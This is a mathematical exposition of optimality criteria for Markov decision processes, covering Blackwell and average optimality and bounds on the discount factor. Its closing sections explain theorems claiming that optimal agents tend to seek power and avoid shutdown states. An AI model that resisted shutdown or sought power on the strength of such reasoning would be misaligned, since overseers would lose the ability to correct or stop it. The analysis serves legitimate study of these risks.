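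A policy that satisfies one of these criteria also satisfies all those with a smaller n. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, describe the comparison between policies as lexicographic. We write each policy's value as a series in powers of 1 - γ, starting with the average reward divided by 1 - γ, and compare the series term by term until two terms differ.

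A policy is Blackwell-optimal exactly when it is n-discount optimal for every n. At discount factors near one, a Blackwell-optimal policy has at least as high a value as any other policy, and dividing the difference by (1 - γ)ⁿ can't make it negative. Conversely, suppose a policy is worse than a Blackwell-optimal one from some state at discount factors near one. The gap is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so near one it behaves like C(1 - γ)ᵏ for some positive C and integer k. Dividing by (1 - γ)ᵏ leaves a shortfall of C in the limit, so the policy fails the criterion for n = k.

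This argument also shows that finitely many levels are enough. The power k is at most the number of times 1 - γ divides the numerator, which is at most the numerator's degree. Grand-Clément and Petrik calculate that this degree is 2N - 1 for an environment with N states, so policies can't stay tied beyond n = 2N - 1 unless their values are equal at every discount factor.

Veinott's bound is much lower, at n = N - 2. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* describes a three-state environment in which two policies both collect a total reward of 2 and tie at n = 0 but not at n = 1, so the bound can't be lower for three states. It can often be lower in larger environments. For deterministic environments with whole-number rewards between -W and W, Gaubert and colleagues prove that a level proportional to √(N log W) is enough. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive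 and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) states a bound proportional to √(N(1 + log W)) without limiting it to deterministic environments. Both papers cover games between two opposing players, which include ordinary Markov decision processes as the one-player case.

Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a method that finds a Blackwell-optimal policy by working through N + 1 levels in order and solving three linear programs at each. They know of no available implementation, and they propose instead solving an ordinary discounted problem with a discount factor close enough to one.

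### How often the two criteria disagree

Ties between recurrent state distributions are rare in one precise sense. Two different distributions d and d′ have the same average reward only if the rewards satisfy

Σₛ (d(s) - d′(s)) r(s) = 0.

If we treat a reward function as a point with one coordinate per state, this equation describes a hyperplane, such as a line in a plane or a plane in space. A hyperplane has no volume, and an environment has finitely many pairs of distributions, so the reward functions that produce a tie between any pair also have no volume in total. For almost every reward function, a single recurrent state distribution therefore has the highest average reward from a given start. A Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, so it must produce that distribution.

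Turner uses this argument to prove that the two criteria select the same distributions for almost all reward functions. So when rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, any given set of recurrent state distributions is equally likely to contain an optimal one under either criterion. In general, the probability is at least as high under average optimality, because ties can only add optimal distributions.

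The result concerns recurrent state distributions, not policies. The routes through c and c′ lead to the same recurrent state distribution, so they have the same average reward whatever the reward function is. But when c and c′ have different rewards, at most one of the routes can be Blackwell optimal. The two criteria therefore almost always lead to the same recurrent state distribution, but they can regularly differ on which routes to it are optimal.

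The exceptions have no volume, but they include many of the simplest reward functions. Turner gives an example with a reward in only one state. In a small environment of this kind, the agent can go up through two states to a terminal state, or down directly to another terminal state. One of the five states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

| Where the reward is | Average-optimal | Blackwell-optimal |
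|---|---|---|
| start | both | both |
| first state on the way up | both | up |
| second state on the way up | both | up |
| upper terminal state | up | up |
| lower terminal state | down | down |

Going up is the only Blackwell-optimal choice for three of the five positions, but going down is average-optimal for four of them. Turner also proves that for almost all reward functions, the criteria agree no matter how the rewards are shuffled among the states. Reward functions like those in the table are exceptions to this result too.

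Ties are also common when rewards can take only a few values. If the rewards in A, B, O and D in the three-choice example can each be only 0 or 1, and c's reward stays fixed, there are 16 reward functions. In six of them, at least two choices tie for the highest average reward. "Go" is among the tied choices in three of the six, where it is average-optimal but not Blackwell-optimal because of c's reward of -4. In the other three, O and D both have a reward of 1, and "stop" and "gamble" have the same value at every discount factor. If the four rewards were drawn from a continuous distribution instead, the probability of a tie would be zero.

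Turner's result is a good reason to ignore ties in a theorem about rewards drawn from a continuous distribution. It gives little reason to ignore them when somebody has written the reward function by hand, because people tend to use whole numbers and leave most states at zero, which makes ties more likely.

### Rewards for reaching a goal

A single reward for reaching a goal may be the most common handwritten reward function. Suppose the agent receives 1 when it arrives and 0 at every other step, including steps after the task ends. Every policy then has an average reward of 0, so a policy that never leaves the starting state is average-optimal, as is one that heads straight for the goal. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria* makes the same point about episodic tasks that end in a terminal state with zero reward, and recommends aiming for Blackwell optimality in them.

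Let T be the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal. The value of a policy is the expected value of γᵀ, counting runs that never arrive as 0. Close to one, this is approximately

p - (1 - γ)τ,

where p is the probability of ever arriving and τ is the expected arrival time, again counting runs that never arrive as 0. The bias of a policy is therefore p, its probability of reaching the goal. If two policies have the same p, the next criterion, n = 1, favours the one with the smaller τ. For instance, suppose one route always reaches the goal after 300 steps, and another reaches it after 3 steps with probability 0.9 and otherwise never does. The safe route is Blackwell-optimal, although it is worth more only at discount factors above about 0.9996. If the fast route were also certain to succeed, both routes would have a bias of 1, and the fast one would win at n = 1.

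Designers can also express such goals by giving a reward of -1 at every step before the agent arrives and 0 from then on, or by treating the goal as a terminal state with a lasting reward of 1.

| Reward function | Value of a policy | Average reward | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 once, on arrival | E[γᵀ] | 0 | p |
| -1 per step until arrival | (E[γᵀ] - 1)/(1 - γ) | p - 1 | -τ |
| 1 per step from arrival on | E[γᵀ]/(1 - γ) | p | -τ |

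At any fixed discount factor between zero and one, all three reward functions rank policies in the same order, because a policy's value under each is higher exactly when E[γᵀ] is higher. They therefore have the same Blackwell-optimal policies. But under the first reward function, average reward doesn't depend on whether a policy reaches the goal, while under the other two it is highest for the policies most likely to reach it.

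As with the endings of a game, reaching the goal can change the average reward only if it has a lasting effect on the rewards. Even then, a route of 3 steps and a route of 300 have the same average reward if both are certain to succeed, and the choice between them depends on bias. If the episodes are joined end to end, the shorter route has the higher average reward, because the average then measures how many goals the agent reaches per step.

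## How close to one the discount factor must be

In the three-choice example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.97 gambles, and one with a discount factor of 0.98 goes to the loop. Blackwell's existence proof guarantees that the best choice stops changing once the discount factor passes some threshold below one, but it doesn't give a usable value for that threshold. The threshold matters for predicting an agent's behaviour from its recurrent state distributions, because the prediction can be wrong at any discount factor below it.

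### The Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the smallest number below one such that the optimal policies at every discount factor between it and one are exactly the Blackwell-optimal policies. Anyone who knows this number, or an upper bound on it that is below one, can find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem.

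In the three-choice example, "go" and "gamble" tie when 4γ² + 1.1γ - 4.9 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.978. This is the Blackwell discount factor, and the total discounted visit count at this value is about 45.

We can estimate this number without solving the equation. When γ is near one, a policy's value is roughly its average reward divided by 1 - γ, plus its bias. "Go" has an average reward 0.1 higher than "gamble" and a bias 4.6 lower, so the two should tie when 0.1/(1 - γ) is about 4.6, which puts γ at about 0.978. A smaller difference in average reward or a larger difference in bias would move the γ at which they tie closer to one. The estimate is good only if the agent settles into its long-run behaviour well within 1/(1 - γ) steps.

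A Blackwell-optimal policy may already be optimal well below the Blackwell discount factor. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, by Dewanto and Gallagher, defines a "critical" discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that other policies can be equally good at discount factors above the critical one. In one of their examples, the only Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal at every discount factor from 1/2 upwards, but another policy is also optimal at 3/4, so the critical discount factor is 1/2 and the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

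A simple choice with the same pattern is between no reward at all and rewards of -9, 42, -64 and 32 over the next four steps, with nothing afterwards. The value of the sequence is

γ(32γ³ - 64γ² + 42γ - 9) = γ(2γ - 1)(4γ - 3)².

This is negative below 1/2 and positive above it, except at 3/4, where it is zero. A program that solves the problem at 3/4 could return either policy. At 0.76 the sequence is better, but only by about 0.0006, so a program that tolerates errors of 0.001 could still return the other policy.

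Grand-Clément and Petrik argue that researchers had often overlooked the difference between the two numbers. All Blackwell-optimal policies share the same critical discount factor, because their values are equal at every discount factor close enough to one. Two policies whose values are equal at infinitely many discount factors have equal values at every discount factor.

Solving the problem at several discount factors doesn't reveal the Blackwell discount factor either. In the three-choice example, a designer who tried 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.97 would get "gamble" each time. Rewards can be chosen to make the best choice switch at any given discount factors, so the last switch can come after any number of trials that gave the same answer.

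### Distant cycles and small differences

Suppose an agent can reach a one-state cycle with a reward of 0.9 in one step. A second one-state cycle has a reward of 1, but it lies k steps further away, along a path without rewards. The values of the two choices are

- near cycle: 0.9γ/(1 - γ)
- far cycle: γ^(k+1)/(1 - γ)

The far cycle is better only when γᵏ is greater than 0.9.

| Extra steps k | The far cycle wins above | 1/(1 - γ) at that point |
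|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.9895 | about 95 |
| 100 | 0.99895 | about 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.99989 | about 9,500 |

The order of the limits therefore matters. For any fixed k, an agent chooses the far cycle once γ is close enough to one, but for any fixed γ below one, it chooses the near cycle once k is large enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent makes the average-optimal choice when the better cycle is 10 steps further away, but not when it is 11 steps further away.

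The discount factor may have to be very close to one even when the better cycle is only one step away. Grand-Clément and Petrik use an environment with two states and deterministic transitions. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0, or take a one-time reward of -1 to move to a terminal state that gives a small reward of ε at every step. Moving is worth -1 + γε/(1 - γ), so it is better when γ is above 1/(1 + ε). This threshold is about 0.990 for ε = 0.01 and 0.9999 for ε = 0.0001. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no discount factor below one is high enough for every environment with two states and two actions, so any general bound must also depend on the rewards or the transition probabilities.

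This result also holds without terminal states. In another version, the agent can stay in either of two states for a reward of 0, or alternate between them, receiving -1 for leaving the first and ε for leaving the second. If ε is slightly above 1, alternating has a positive average reward, but from the first state it is worthwhile only when γ is above 1/ε.

### A bound for every finite environment

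The number of states, the sizes of the rewards and the precision of the transition probabilities together give a bound on how close to one the discount factor must be. Grand-Clément and Petrik start from the discount factors at which two policies have the same value from some state. Each of these is a root of a polynomial p, the numerator of the difference between the two values. The number 1 is also a root of p, because the determinants used to calculate the values are zero there. Multiplying p by a suitable number makes its coefficients whole numbers, and a theorem that Rump proved in 1979 limits how close together two different roots of such a polynomial can be. Any discount factor below one at which the two policies have the same value must therefore be at least a certain distance from one.

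For the three-choice example, multiplying the equation for the tie by 10 gives

q(γ) = 40γ² + 11γ - 49.

At γ = 1, q is 2. Its slope between 0 and 1 is at most 80 + 11 = 91, so any root in that range is at least 2/91, or about 0.02198, away from one. The actual distance is 0.02219. In general, a polynomial with integer coefficients that isn't zero at one has an absolute value of at least 1 there, so it can have a root very close to one only if some coefficients are large or the degree is high.

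For an environment with n states, the general bound on the distance is

η = 1 / (2 × N^(N/2 + 2) × (L + 1)^N),

where

N = 2n - 1 and L = 2 × n × r × m^(2n) × 4ⁿ.

N is the degree of p, and L is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The published theorem describes m as the maximum "bit-size" of the numbers in the environment, which would be the length of a number in binary. In the proof, however, every probability and reward is a whole number divided by m, so m has to be a common denominator. In the proof, r is the largest absolute value among the numerators of the rewards.

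The three-choice example has six states. Its probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and its reward of 1.2 have the common denominator 20, so m = 20, and the reward of -4 is -80/20, so r = 80. These values give N = 11, L ≈ 1.6 × 10²² and η ≈ 4 × 10⁻²⁵³. The theorem guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy at a discount factor of 1 - η, but in this example any discount factor above 0.978 is high enough.

The bound also depends on how we write the same problem. If we multiply all the rewards by 5, the agent's choices don't change, but the rewards become whole numbers and the common denominator falls to 4. The bound is then about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹.

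Allamigeon and colleagues get a far better bound by comparing fewer policies. If a policy isn't optimal at some discount factor, changing its action in a single state is enough to improve it. They therefore need to compare only pairs of policies that differ in one state. They also replace the discount factor with the interest rate ρ = (1 - γ)/γ, which approaches zero as γ approaches one. The resulting polynomials have a degree of at most n - 1, and no coefficient is larger than

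K = 2 × W × M^(n-1) × C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋),

where W is the largest whole-number reward, ignoring signs, M is the common denominator of the probabilities, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Cauchy's bound implies that a polynomial with whole-number coefficients no larger than K has no positive root below 1/(1 + K). For the three-choice example with its rewards multiplied by 5, W is 20 and M is 4, so K is 40 × 1,024 × 35 = 1,433,600. The interest rate at the last tie is therefore at least about 7 × 10⁻⁷, and a discount factor of 0.9999995 is high enough. This is still much closer to one than the example requires, but an ordinary computer can work with it.

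No bound of this kind can avoid getting very close to one as the number of states grows. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that their limits on the degree and the coefficients are essentially as good as possible, using an environment that we can restate as a game of coin tosses. The agent can stay at the beginning for a reward of 0, or pay 3 to try to win nine tosses in a row. A loss sends it back to the beginning, and nine wins take it to a terminal state with a reward of 1 at every step. An agent that keeps trying wins eventually, with probability one, so its average reward is 1. But each attempt succeeds with probability 1/512, so trying is worthwhile only when

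γ⁹/(1 - γ) > 3 × 512.

In the ten-state game, this needs a discount factor γ above about 0.99935. With thirty states, the agent has to win 29 tosses in a row, and 1 - γ has to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Deterministic environments are easier if we only want an average-optimal policy. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a discount factor is high enough if 1/(1 - γ) is greater than 8Wn³. The cube comes from the two quantities in the earlier estimate. Each cycle's mean reward is a whole number divided by at most n, so two different means differ by at least 1/n². The path to a cycle has fewer than n steps and each reward is at most W in size, so differences in bias are at most roughly proportional to Wn. Dividing the gap in means by the difference in bias gives something proportional to 1/(Wn³).

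When the far cycle is 100 steps further away, there are 103 states. Multiplying the rewards by 10 as well makes W = 10, and the rule requires a discount factor within about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ of one, although 0.999 is enough.

Blackwell optimality is harder to guarantee, even in deterministic environments, because policies with equal averages can differ by much smaller amounts. Allamigeon and colleagues review results showing that 1/(1 - γ) has to grow faster than any power of n for some of these environments. Gaubert and colleagues gave the first bounds for criteria stricter than average optimality, but in environments with chance they had to assume a single recurrent class. Allamigeon and colleagues then gave the first bounds for the intermediate criteria, such as bias optimality, that cover environments with chance and several recurrent classes.

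### Choosing the discount factor from the span of the bias

A designer may need only an average reward close to the best one, λ. If λ is the same from every state, the environment's bias can then give a much more practical discount factor.

Under that condition we can choose the numbers h(s), which limited the agent's total reward in the argument for fixed policies, so that for every state s and action a,

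r(s) + Σⱼ P(j | s, a) h(j) ≤ λ + h(s),

and in each state at least one action makes the two sides equal. They measure how good each state is as a starting point once we subtract the common average. Their *span* is the largest h(s) minus the smallest.

An agent that always takes an action for which the two sides are equal gets the average λ. Its expected reward at each step is λ plus the present value of h, minus the expected next one. If we discount these rewards and add them up, the total is λ/(1 - γ), plus h at the start, minus a weighted average of h over the later states. The difference between the last two terms can't be below minus the span. The agent's discounted value from any state is therefore at least

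λ/(1 - γ) - span.

Now take a policy that is optimal at γ and write V(s) for its value from s. From every state, V(s) is at least as high as the value we have just calculated, and

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σⱼ P(j | s) V(j).

Multiply this equation by the policy's long-run share d(s) of each state and add up over the states. Because d is stationary, the long-run average of V one step later equals its average now, so

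Σₛ d(s) r(s) = (1 - γ) Σₛ d(s) V(s).

The left side is the policy's average reward. Putting in the lower bound on V gives

average reward ≥ λ - (1 - γ) × span.

In an environment with a span of 20, for example, a discount factor of 0.9995 limits the loss to 0.01 per step. This holds for every policy that is optimal at that discount factor.

It also gives a condition for average optimality. If every policy that isn't average-optimal loses at least some amount Δ per step from every state, a discounted-optimal policy must be average-optimal once (1 - γ) × span is below Δ. To test this on the far cycle with k = 100, we let the agent leave the near cycle and return to the start. The best average reward is then 1 from every state. The value of h is 0 on the far cycle, -101 at the start, and -101.1 on the near cycle, where the agent collects 0.9 before it goes back.

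The span is 101.1, and the second-best long-run behaviour, staying in the near cycle, earns 0.1 less per step than the far cycle. Any discount factor above 1 - 0.1/101.1, or about 0.99901, therefore leads the agent to the far cycle. This bound is nearly tight, because an agent already in the near cycle leaves it only when γ¹⁰¹ > 0.9, which requires a discount factor above about 0.99896.

The span is rarely known in advance, but travel times limit it. If the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D expected steps, it loses at most λ minus the lowest reward on each step of the way, so the span is at most D times that difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and D is 50, a discount factor of 0.9998 keeps the loss to at most 0.01 per step.

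The argument doesn't apply to the three-choice example, where the best average reward depends on the starting state. Earlier methods for finding average-optimal policies by solving discounted problems relied on conditions that exclude such cases. Grand-Clément and Petrik cite Ross, who in 1968 assumed that every transition probability is above some positive number, and a 2022 paper by Wang, Wang and Yang on *weakly communicating* environments, where the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that are transient under every policy. A program can check whether an environment is weakly communicating in time polynomial in the environment's size. Checking whether every policy has a single recurrent class is NP-hard, so no known method always does it in polynomial time.

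### When the environment is only partly known

The general bounds assume that the designer knows every reward and probability. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only a set that contains the transition probabilities. Grand-Clément and Petrik extend their bound to two kinds of set with finitely many corners: those that limit the largest deviation from estimated probabilities and those that limit the sum of the deviations. The formula is the same except that 2m replaces m. *On the interplay between average and discount optimality in robust MDPs* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2025) also computes average-optimal policies for robust processes by solving discounted problems.

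A learning agent has to estimate the rewards and probabilities from experience, and its estimates can be too imprecise to determine the Blackwell discount factor. In the environment where the agent pays 1 for a lasting reward of ε, suppose it has estimated ε as 0.001, with an error of up to 0.002. If ε is 0.003, paying is optimal at discount factors above 0.997. If ε is negative, paying is wrong at every discount factor. More data will settle the question if ε isn't zero, but the agent can't know in advance how much it needs.

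In *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, Boone and Tuynman (2026) study this problem for average optimality, bias optimality and the stricter criteria up to Blackwell optimality. For each criterion, they construct a learning algorithm whose probability of choosing a wrong policy tends to zero. They also characterise the environments in which such an algorithm can stop after a finite time.

### Computing time and rounding

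Always using a discount factor extremely close to one might avoid these calculations, but the first drawback is computing time. Allamigeon and colleagues note that the upper bound on the number of rounds for strategy iteration, the version of policy iteration for games, grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 - γ). For some methods that learn without a model of the environment, the corresponding guarantee grows with the cube of 1/(1 - γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies these guarantees by about 10 and 1,000, respectively. At the general bound for the three-choice example, 1/(1 - γ) is about 10²⁵².

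Linear programming avoids this growth because its running time depends on the number of digits in the discount factor rather than on how close the factor is to one. Grand-Clément and Petrik use this to prove that a program can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. The discount factor for the three-choice example would have more than 250 decimal digits.

Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can't represent a discount factor this close to one. The largest number below one that it can represent is about 1 - 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a program would round the discount factor to one. The matrix I - γP then has no inverse, so the formula for the visit counts is undefined.

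Rounding causes errors well before that. Many machine-learning programs use 32-bit numbers, and the largest of these below one is about 0.99999994. At that discount factor, a policy with an average reward of 1 has a value of about 16.8 million, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are at least 1 apart. In the example with the states X and Y, the two average-optimal policies differ in value by only about 1/6, so rounding would usually erase the difference. A discount factor that is high enough in theory can therefore be too high in practice. Calculating each policy's average reward and bias separately avoids the problem, because the biases are then not added to a much larger common term.

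### Environments with infinitely many states

Every finite environment has a Blackwell discount factor because it has finitely many policies and a longest possible path without repetition. Neither is true when an agent walks along an endless line, one state further at each step. The agent visits the state i steps from the start once, so that state's normalised weight is (1 - γ)γⁱ, which tends to zero as γ approaches one. The weight spreads further along the line as γ grows, with half of it on the first 69 states at a discount factor of 0.99 and on the first 693 at 0.999. The weights add up to one at every discount factor below one, but their limits are all zero and so don't form a distribution.

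The average reward can still exist. If every state on the line has a reward of 1, the agent's average reward is 1, but multiplying the limiting shares by the rewards gives 0.

Returning to a state for ever doesn't guarantee a positive share either. Suppose that the line extends in both directions and the agent moves left or right with probability 1/2 each. With probability one it returns to its starting state infinitely often. The normalised weight of that state is

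√((1 - γ)/(1 + γ)),

which is about 0.071 at a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.022 at 0.999, and tends to zero. In a finite environment, every state that the agent keeps returning to has a positive long-run share.

Grand-Clément and Petrik note that a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist when there are infinitely many states or actions. To see how this can happen, suppose that the agent on the endless line can stop in any state and stay there. Stopping n steps from the start gives a reward of n/(n + 1) at every step from then on, and walking gives nothing. The value of stopping there is

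γⁿ × n/((n + 1)(1 - γ)).

After n steps, walking one more step before stopping is better when 1 - γ is less than 1/(n + 1)². The best place to stop is 3 steps from the start at a discount factor of 0.9, and 31 steps at 0.999. For every stopping place, a later one is better at all discount factors close enough to one. Walking for ever is worth nothing, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. No policy is average-optimal either, since the agent can get an average reward as close to 1 as it likes but never exactly 1.

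## What power-seeking theorems draw from recurrent state distributions

The recurrent state distributions available from a state depend on the environment, not on the rewards, so we can compare two states by their lists of distributions before choosing a reward function. Turner and colleagues used such comparisons to clarify a dispute about artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, because power helps with most goals. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador had replied that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed living things' instinct to dominate others. Turner and colleagues modelled the intelligent agent as an optimal policy in a finite environment and proved theorems about where such policies tend to go.

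### POWER at a discount factor of one

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function stands for a goal, and the value of an optimal policy from a state measures how well the agent can achieve that goal from there. Averaging this value over many reward functions gives a first measure of power, but it has two faults. It includes the reward in the agent's present state, which the agent can't influence, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches one. The corrected measure, which they write in capitals, is

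POWER(s, γ) = ((1 - γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) - r(s)],

where V*(s) is the value of an optimal policy from s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions with bounded rewards. Subtracting r(s) leaves the rewards from the next step onwards. Dividing by γ removes that one step of delay, and multiplying by 1 - γ converts the total into reward per step.

In terms of visits, V*(s) - r(s) is the largest value that any policy's visit distribution gives after we remove the first visit to s. As γ approaches one, 1/γ tends to 1, the removed visit has a normalised weight of 1 - γ and so vanishes, and the normalised visit distribution tends to a recurrent state distribution. There are finitely many policies and the rewards are bounded, so the limit passes through both the maximum and the average:

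POWER(s, 1) = E[ max over d in RSD(s) of Σ d(s′) r(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all states s′. POWER at a discount factor of one is the best average reward from s, averaged over reward functions. It depends only on the distributions that the agent can reach, and we can leave out the dominated ones because they never raise the maximum.

If the agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other, both states have the same best average reward for every reward function, and so the same POWER at γ = 1. When γ is below one, Turner and colleagues show that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 - γ times the range of the rewards. An agent with a discount factor near one therefore gains or loses much POWER only through moves that it can't quickly undo.

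An older measure, information-theoretic *empowerment*, depends on how many states an agent can reach in exactly n steps. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which a state's empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so empowerment has no long-run limit. POWER always has one because discounting averages over time.

### A terminal state, a loop and two places to stay

The case study is Turner and colleagues' running example, which has eight states and deterministic transitions. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or go to a terminal state called "end". Going left leads through an entry state to a pair of states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 or move to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1 on the next step. Going right leads through an entry state to R1 and R2, where the agent can stay in either state or switch between them.

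Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. One such number has an expected value of 1/2, and the larger of two has an expected value of 2/3. An agent in the terminal state can only stay there, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3.

An agent in L1 can stay, for an average reward of r(L1), or alternate, for half of r(L1) + r(L2). The better of these is

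½ r(L1) + ½ max(r(L1), r(L2)),

because the agent has to be in L1 at least every other step and can choose the better state for the rest of its time. The expected value is ½ × 1/2 + ½ × 2/3 = 7/12.

| State | POWER as γ approaches 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| end | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L1 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| L2 | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.583 |
| R1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead has as much POWER in L1 as in R1, because it can choose between two next states in each. In L2 it has no choice of next state, so its POWER there is as low as in the terminal state. At a discount factor of one, L1 and L2 have the same POWER because the agent can reach the same recurrent state distributions from both. The start state has more POWER than any of these, about 0.81, because the agent can still reach all six distributions from there.

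With the same random rewards, the opening move that leads to the highest average reward is ending for about 24 per cent of reward functions, going left for 29 per cent and going right for 47 per cent. If the agent cares only about the next step, the three moves are equally likely to be best.

### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems need a weaker assumption than uniformly random rewards, which are convenient to assume but not how anyone chooses reward functions. A claim holds for *most* reward functions if, for any assignment of rewards to states, shuffling the rewards among the states makes the claim strictly true at least as often as it makes the opposite strictly true.

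In the case study, one state has a reward of 1 and the other seven have a reward of 0. Shuffling these rewards among the states produces eight reward functions. In four of them, the reward of 1 is in L1, L2, R1 or R2, and the agent does better to avoid the terminal state. In one, it is in the terminal state, and the agent does better to go there. In the other three, it is in the start or an entry state, so every policy has an average reward of 0 and all the distributions tie.

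This definition of "most" also allows an exact tie. With the same eight reward functions, left beats right twice and right beats left twice. Turner and colleagues therefore add a condition to each theorem under which the comparison can't also hold in the opposite direction. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions by shuffling which state gets which random reward.

### More distributions, more POWER

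In the case study, if we swap the label L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and the loop on the left becomes the loop on the right. Every recurrent state distribution available from L1 therefore has a copy among those available from R1. From R1, the agent can also stay in R2.

Proposition 6.12 of Turner and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every non-dominated distribution available from s′ into a distribution available from s. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, s has at least as much POWER as s′ at a discount factor of one. If s also has a non-dominated distribution that isn't one of these relabeled distributions, the reverse is false.

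The proof swaps rewards along with labels. Suppose the rewards are 4 in L1, 8 in L2, 5 in R1 and 1 in R2. The best average reward from L1 is 6, earned by alternating between L1 and L2. The best from R1 is 5, earned by staying there, so L1 is better. After the swap, the rewards are 5 in L1, 1 in L2, 4 in R1 and 8 in R2. The best average reward is now 5 from L1 and 8 from R1, so R1 is better.

The swap always turns a reward function that favours L1 into one that favours R1. R1 has a copy of each of L1's distributions, so after the swap the agent can do at least as well from R1 as it could from L1 before, and no better from L1 than it could from R1 before. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many in this count favour R1 as favour L1.

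The copies have to be available from s, but they can be dominated there. For example, the loop between R1 and R2 is dominated, but it still serves as the copy of the non-dominated loop between L1 and L2.

### Where average-optimal agents end up

While POWER compares states, Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that are available from the same state. If D contains a relabelled copy of D′, average-optimal policies tend to end up in D at least as often as in D′, provided that no other non-dominated distribution available from that state shares a state with those in D or D′. If D also contains a non-dominated distribution that isn't a copy of one in D′, it is not true that these policies tend to end up in D′ at least as often as in D.

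In the case study, let D be the three distributions on the right and D′ the two on the left. The only other distribution is on the terminal state, which no distribution in D or D′ includes, so the theorem applies. For most reward functions, ending up on the right is average-optimal at least as often as ending up on the left.

The proof needs the condition about shared states because swapping rewards between D′ and D must not change the average reward of any competitor outside them. Otherwise, an improved competitor could beat both. For example, staying in L1 and staying in the terminal state are relabelled copies of each other, so without the condition the theorem would hold in both directions. If rewards are independent and drawn from the same distribution, shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the two options would have to be equally likely to be best. With uniform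 rewards, however, the terminal state is best for about 24 per cent of reward functions and staying in L1 for 20 per cent. The loop between L1 and L2 also uses L1, and it beats staying in L1 whenever L2 has the higher reward.

Corollary 6.14 avoids the condition by comparing a single one-state cycle with all the other distributions, so none is left out of the comparison. If the agent can reach at least two one-state cycles with certainty, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than any given one of them. If it can also reach a third with certainty, the converse, that they tend to end up in the given cycle, is false.

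The corollary guarantees only that the other distributions are average-optimal in at least as many shuffles of the rewards. Turner and colleagues leave open whether having many possible relabellings makes the tendency stronger. For one-state cycles, we can answer part of this question by counting. Suppose the agent can reach n of them and all rewards are different. Staying in a given one can be average-optimal only if it has the highest reward of the n, which happens in exactly 1/n of shuffles. With a thousand one-state cycles, staying in any particular one is therefore average-optimal in at most 0.1 per cent of shuffles.

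### From one-state cycles to shutdown

Corollary 6.14 doesn't imply that an agent avoids entering a one-state cycle. Turner and colleagues point out, for example, that average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever in the middle of a room, but may cross that spot on the way to somewhere else.

An agent that enters a terminal state, however, can't leave it. If transitions are deterministic, any policy that enters the state is certain to end up there, so if ending up there isn't average-optimal, neither is the policy. An average-optimal policy may carry some risk of entering if transitions are random, as "gamble" does in the three-choice example when D's reward is high enough. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many models where a terminal state represents shutdown, average-optimal policies tend to avoid it.

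"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives an example from Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but discarding the score. In the position shown, going left kills the player at once and leads to a terminal "game over" state. Other moves let the player reach thousands of recurrent state distributions, many of them concentrated on a single state. Going left leads to only one, so it isn't average-optimal for most reward functions.

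Many of the other one-state cycles in Pac-Man are also "game over" screens, with the dots and ghosts in different places. An agent that avoids the ghost on its left may be heading for a different death, because its reward function gives that screen a higher reward. The corollary shows that most reward functions favour avoiding this particular ending now, but not that they favour staying alive for ever.

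The result depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose an agent can only shut down or alternate for ever between two working states, A and B. The corollary doesn't apply, because only one cycle has a single state. If rewards are uniformly random, shutdown is best half the time. Working is best for two of the three ways to give one state a reward of 1 and the others 0, and shutdown is best for two of the three ways to give one state a reward of 0 and the others 1.

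The shutdown result also requires the terminal state's reward to be shuffled along with the others, which rules out the convention of fixing that reward at zero. In the case study, with the other rewards uniform between 0 and 1, that convention would reduce the share of reward functions for which "end" is best from 24 per cent to almost none. With the other rewards between -1 and 0, "end" would be best for all of them. The shutdown result therefore applies to goals that score the world after the agent is off in the same way as before.

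### End points and first moves

Several first moves may lead to the same long-run outcome, and Theorem 6.13 doesn't distinguish between them. Turner and colleagues get a result about actions at a fork, where two actions lead to sets of recurrent state distributions with no states in common. If the set behind one action contains a relabelled copy of the set behind the other, that action tends to be average-optimal and to lead to more POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

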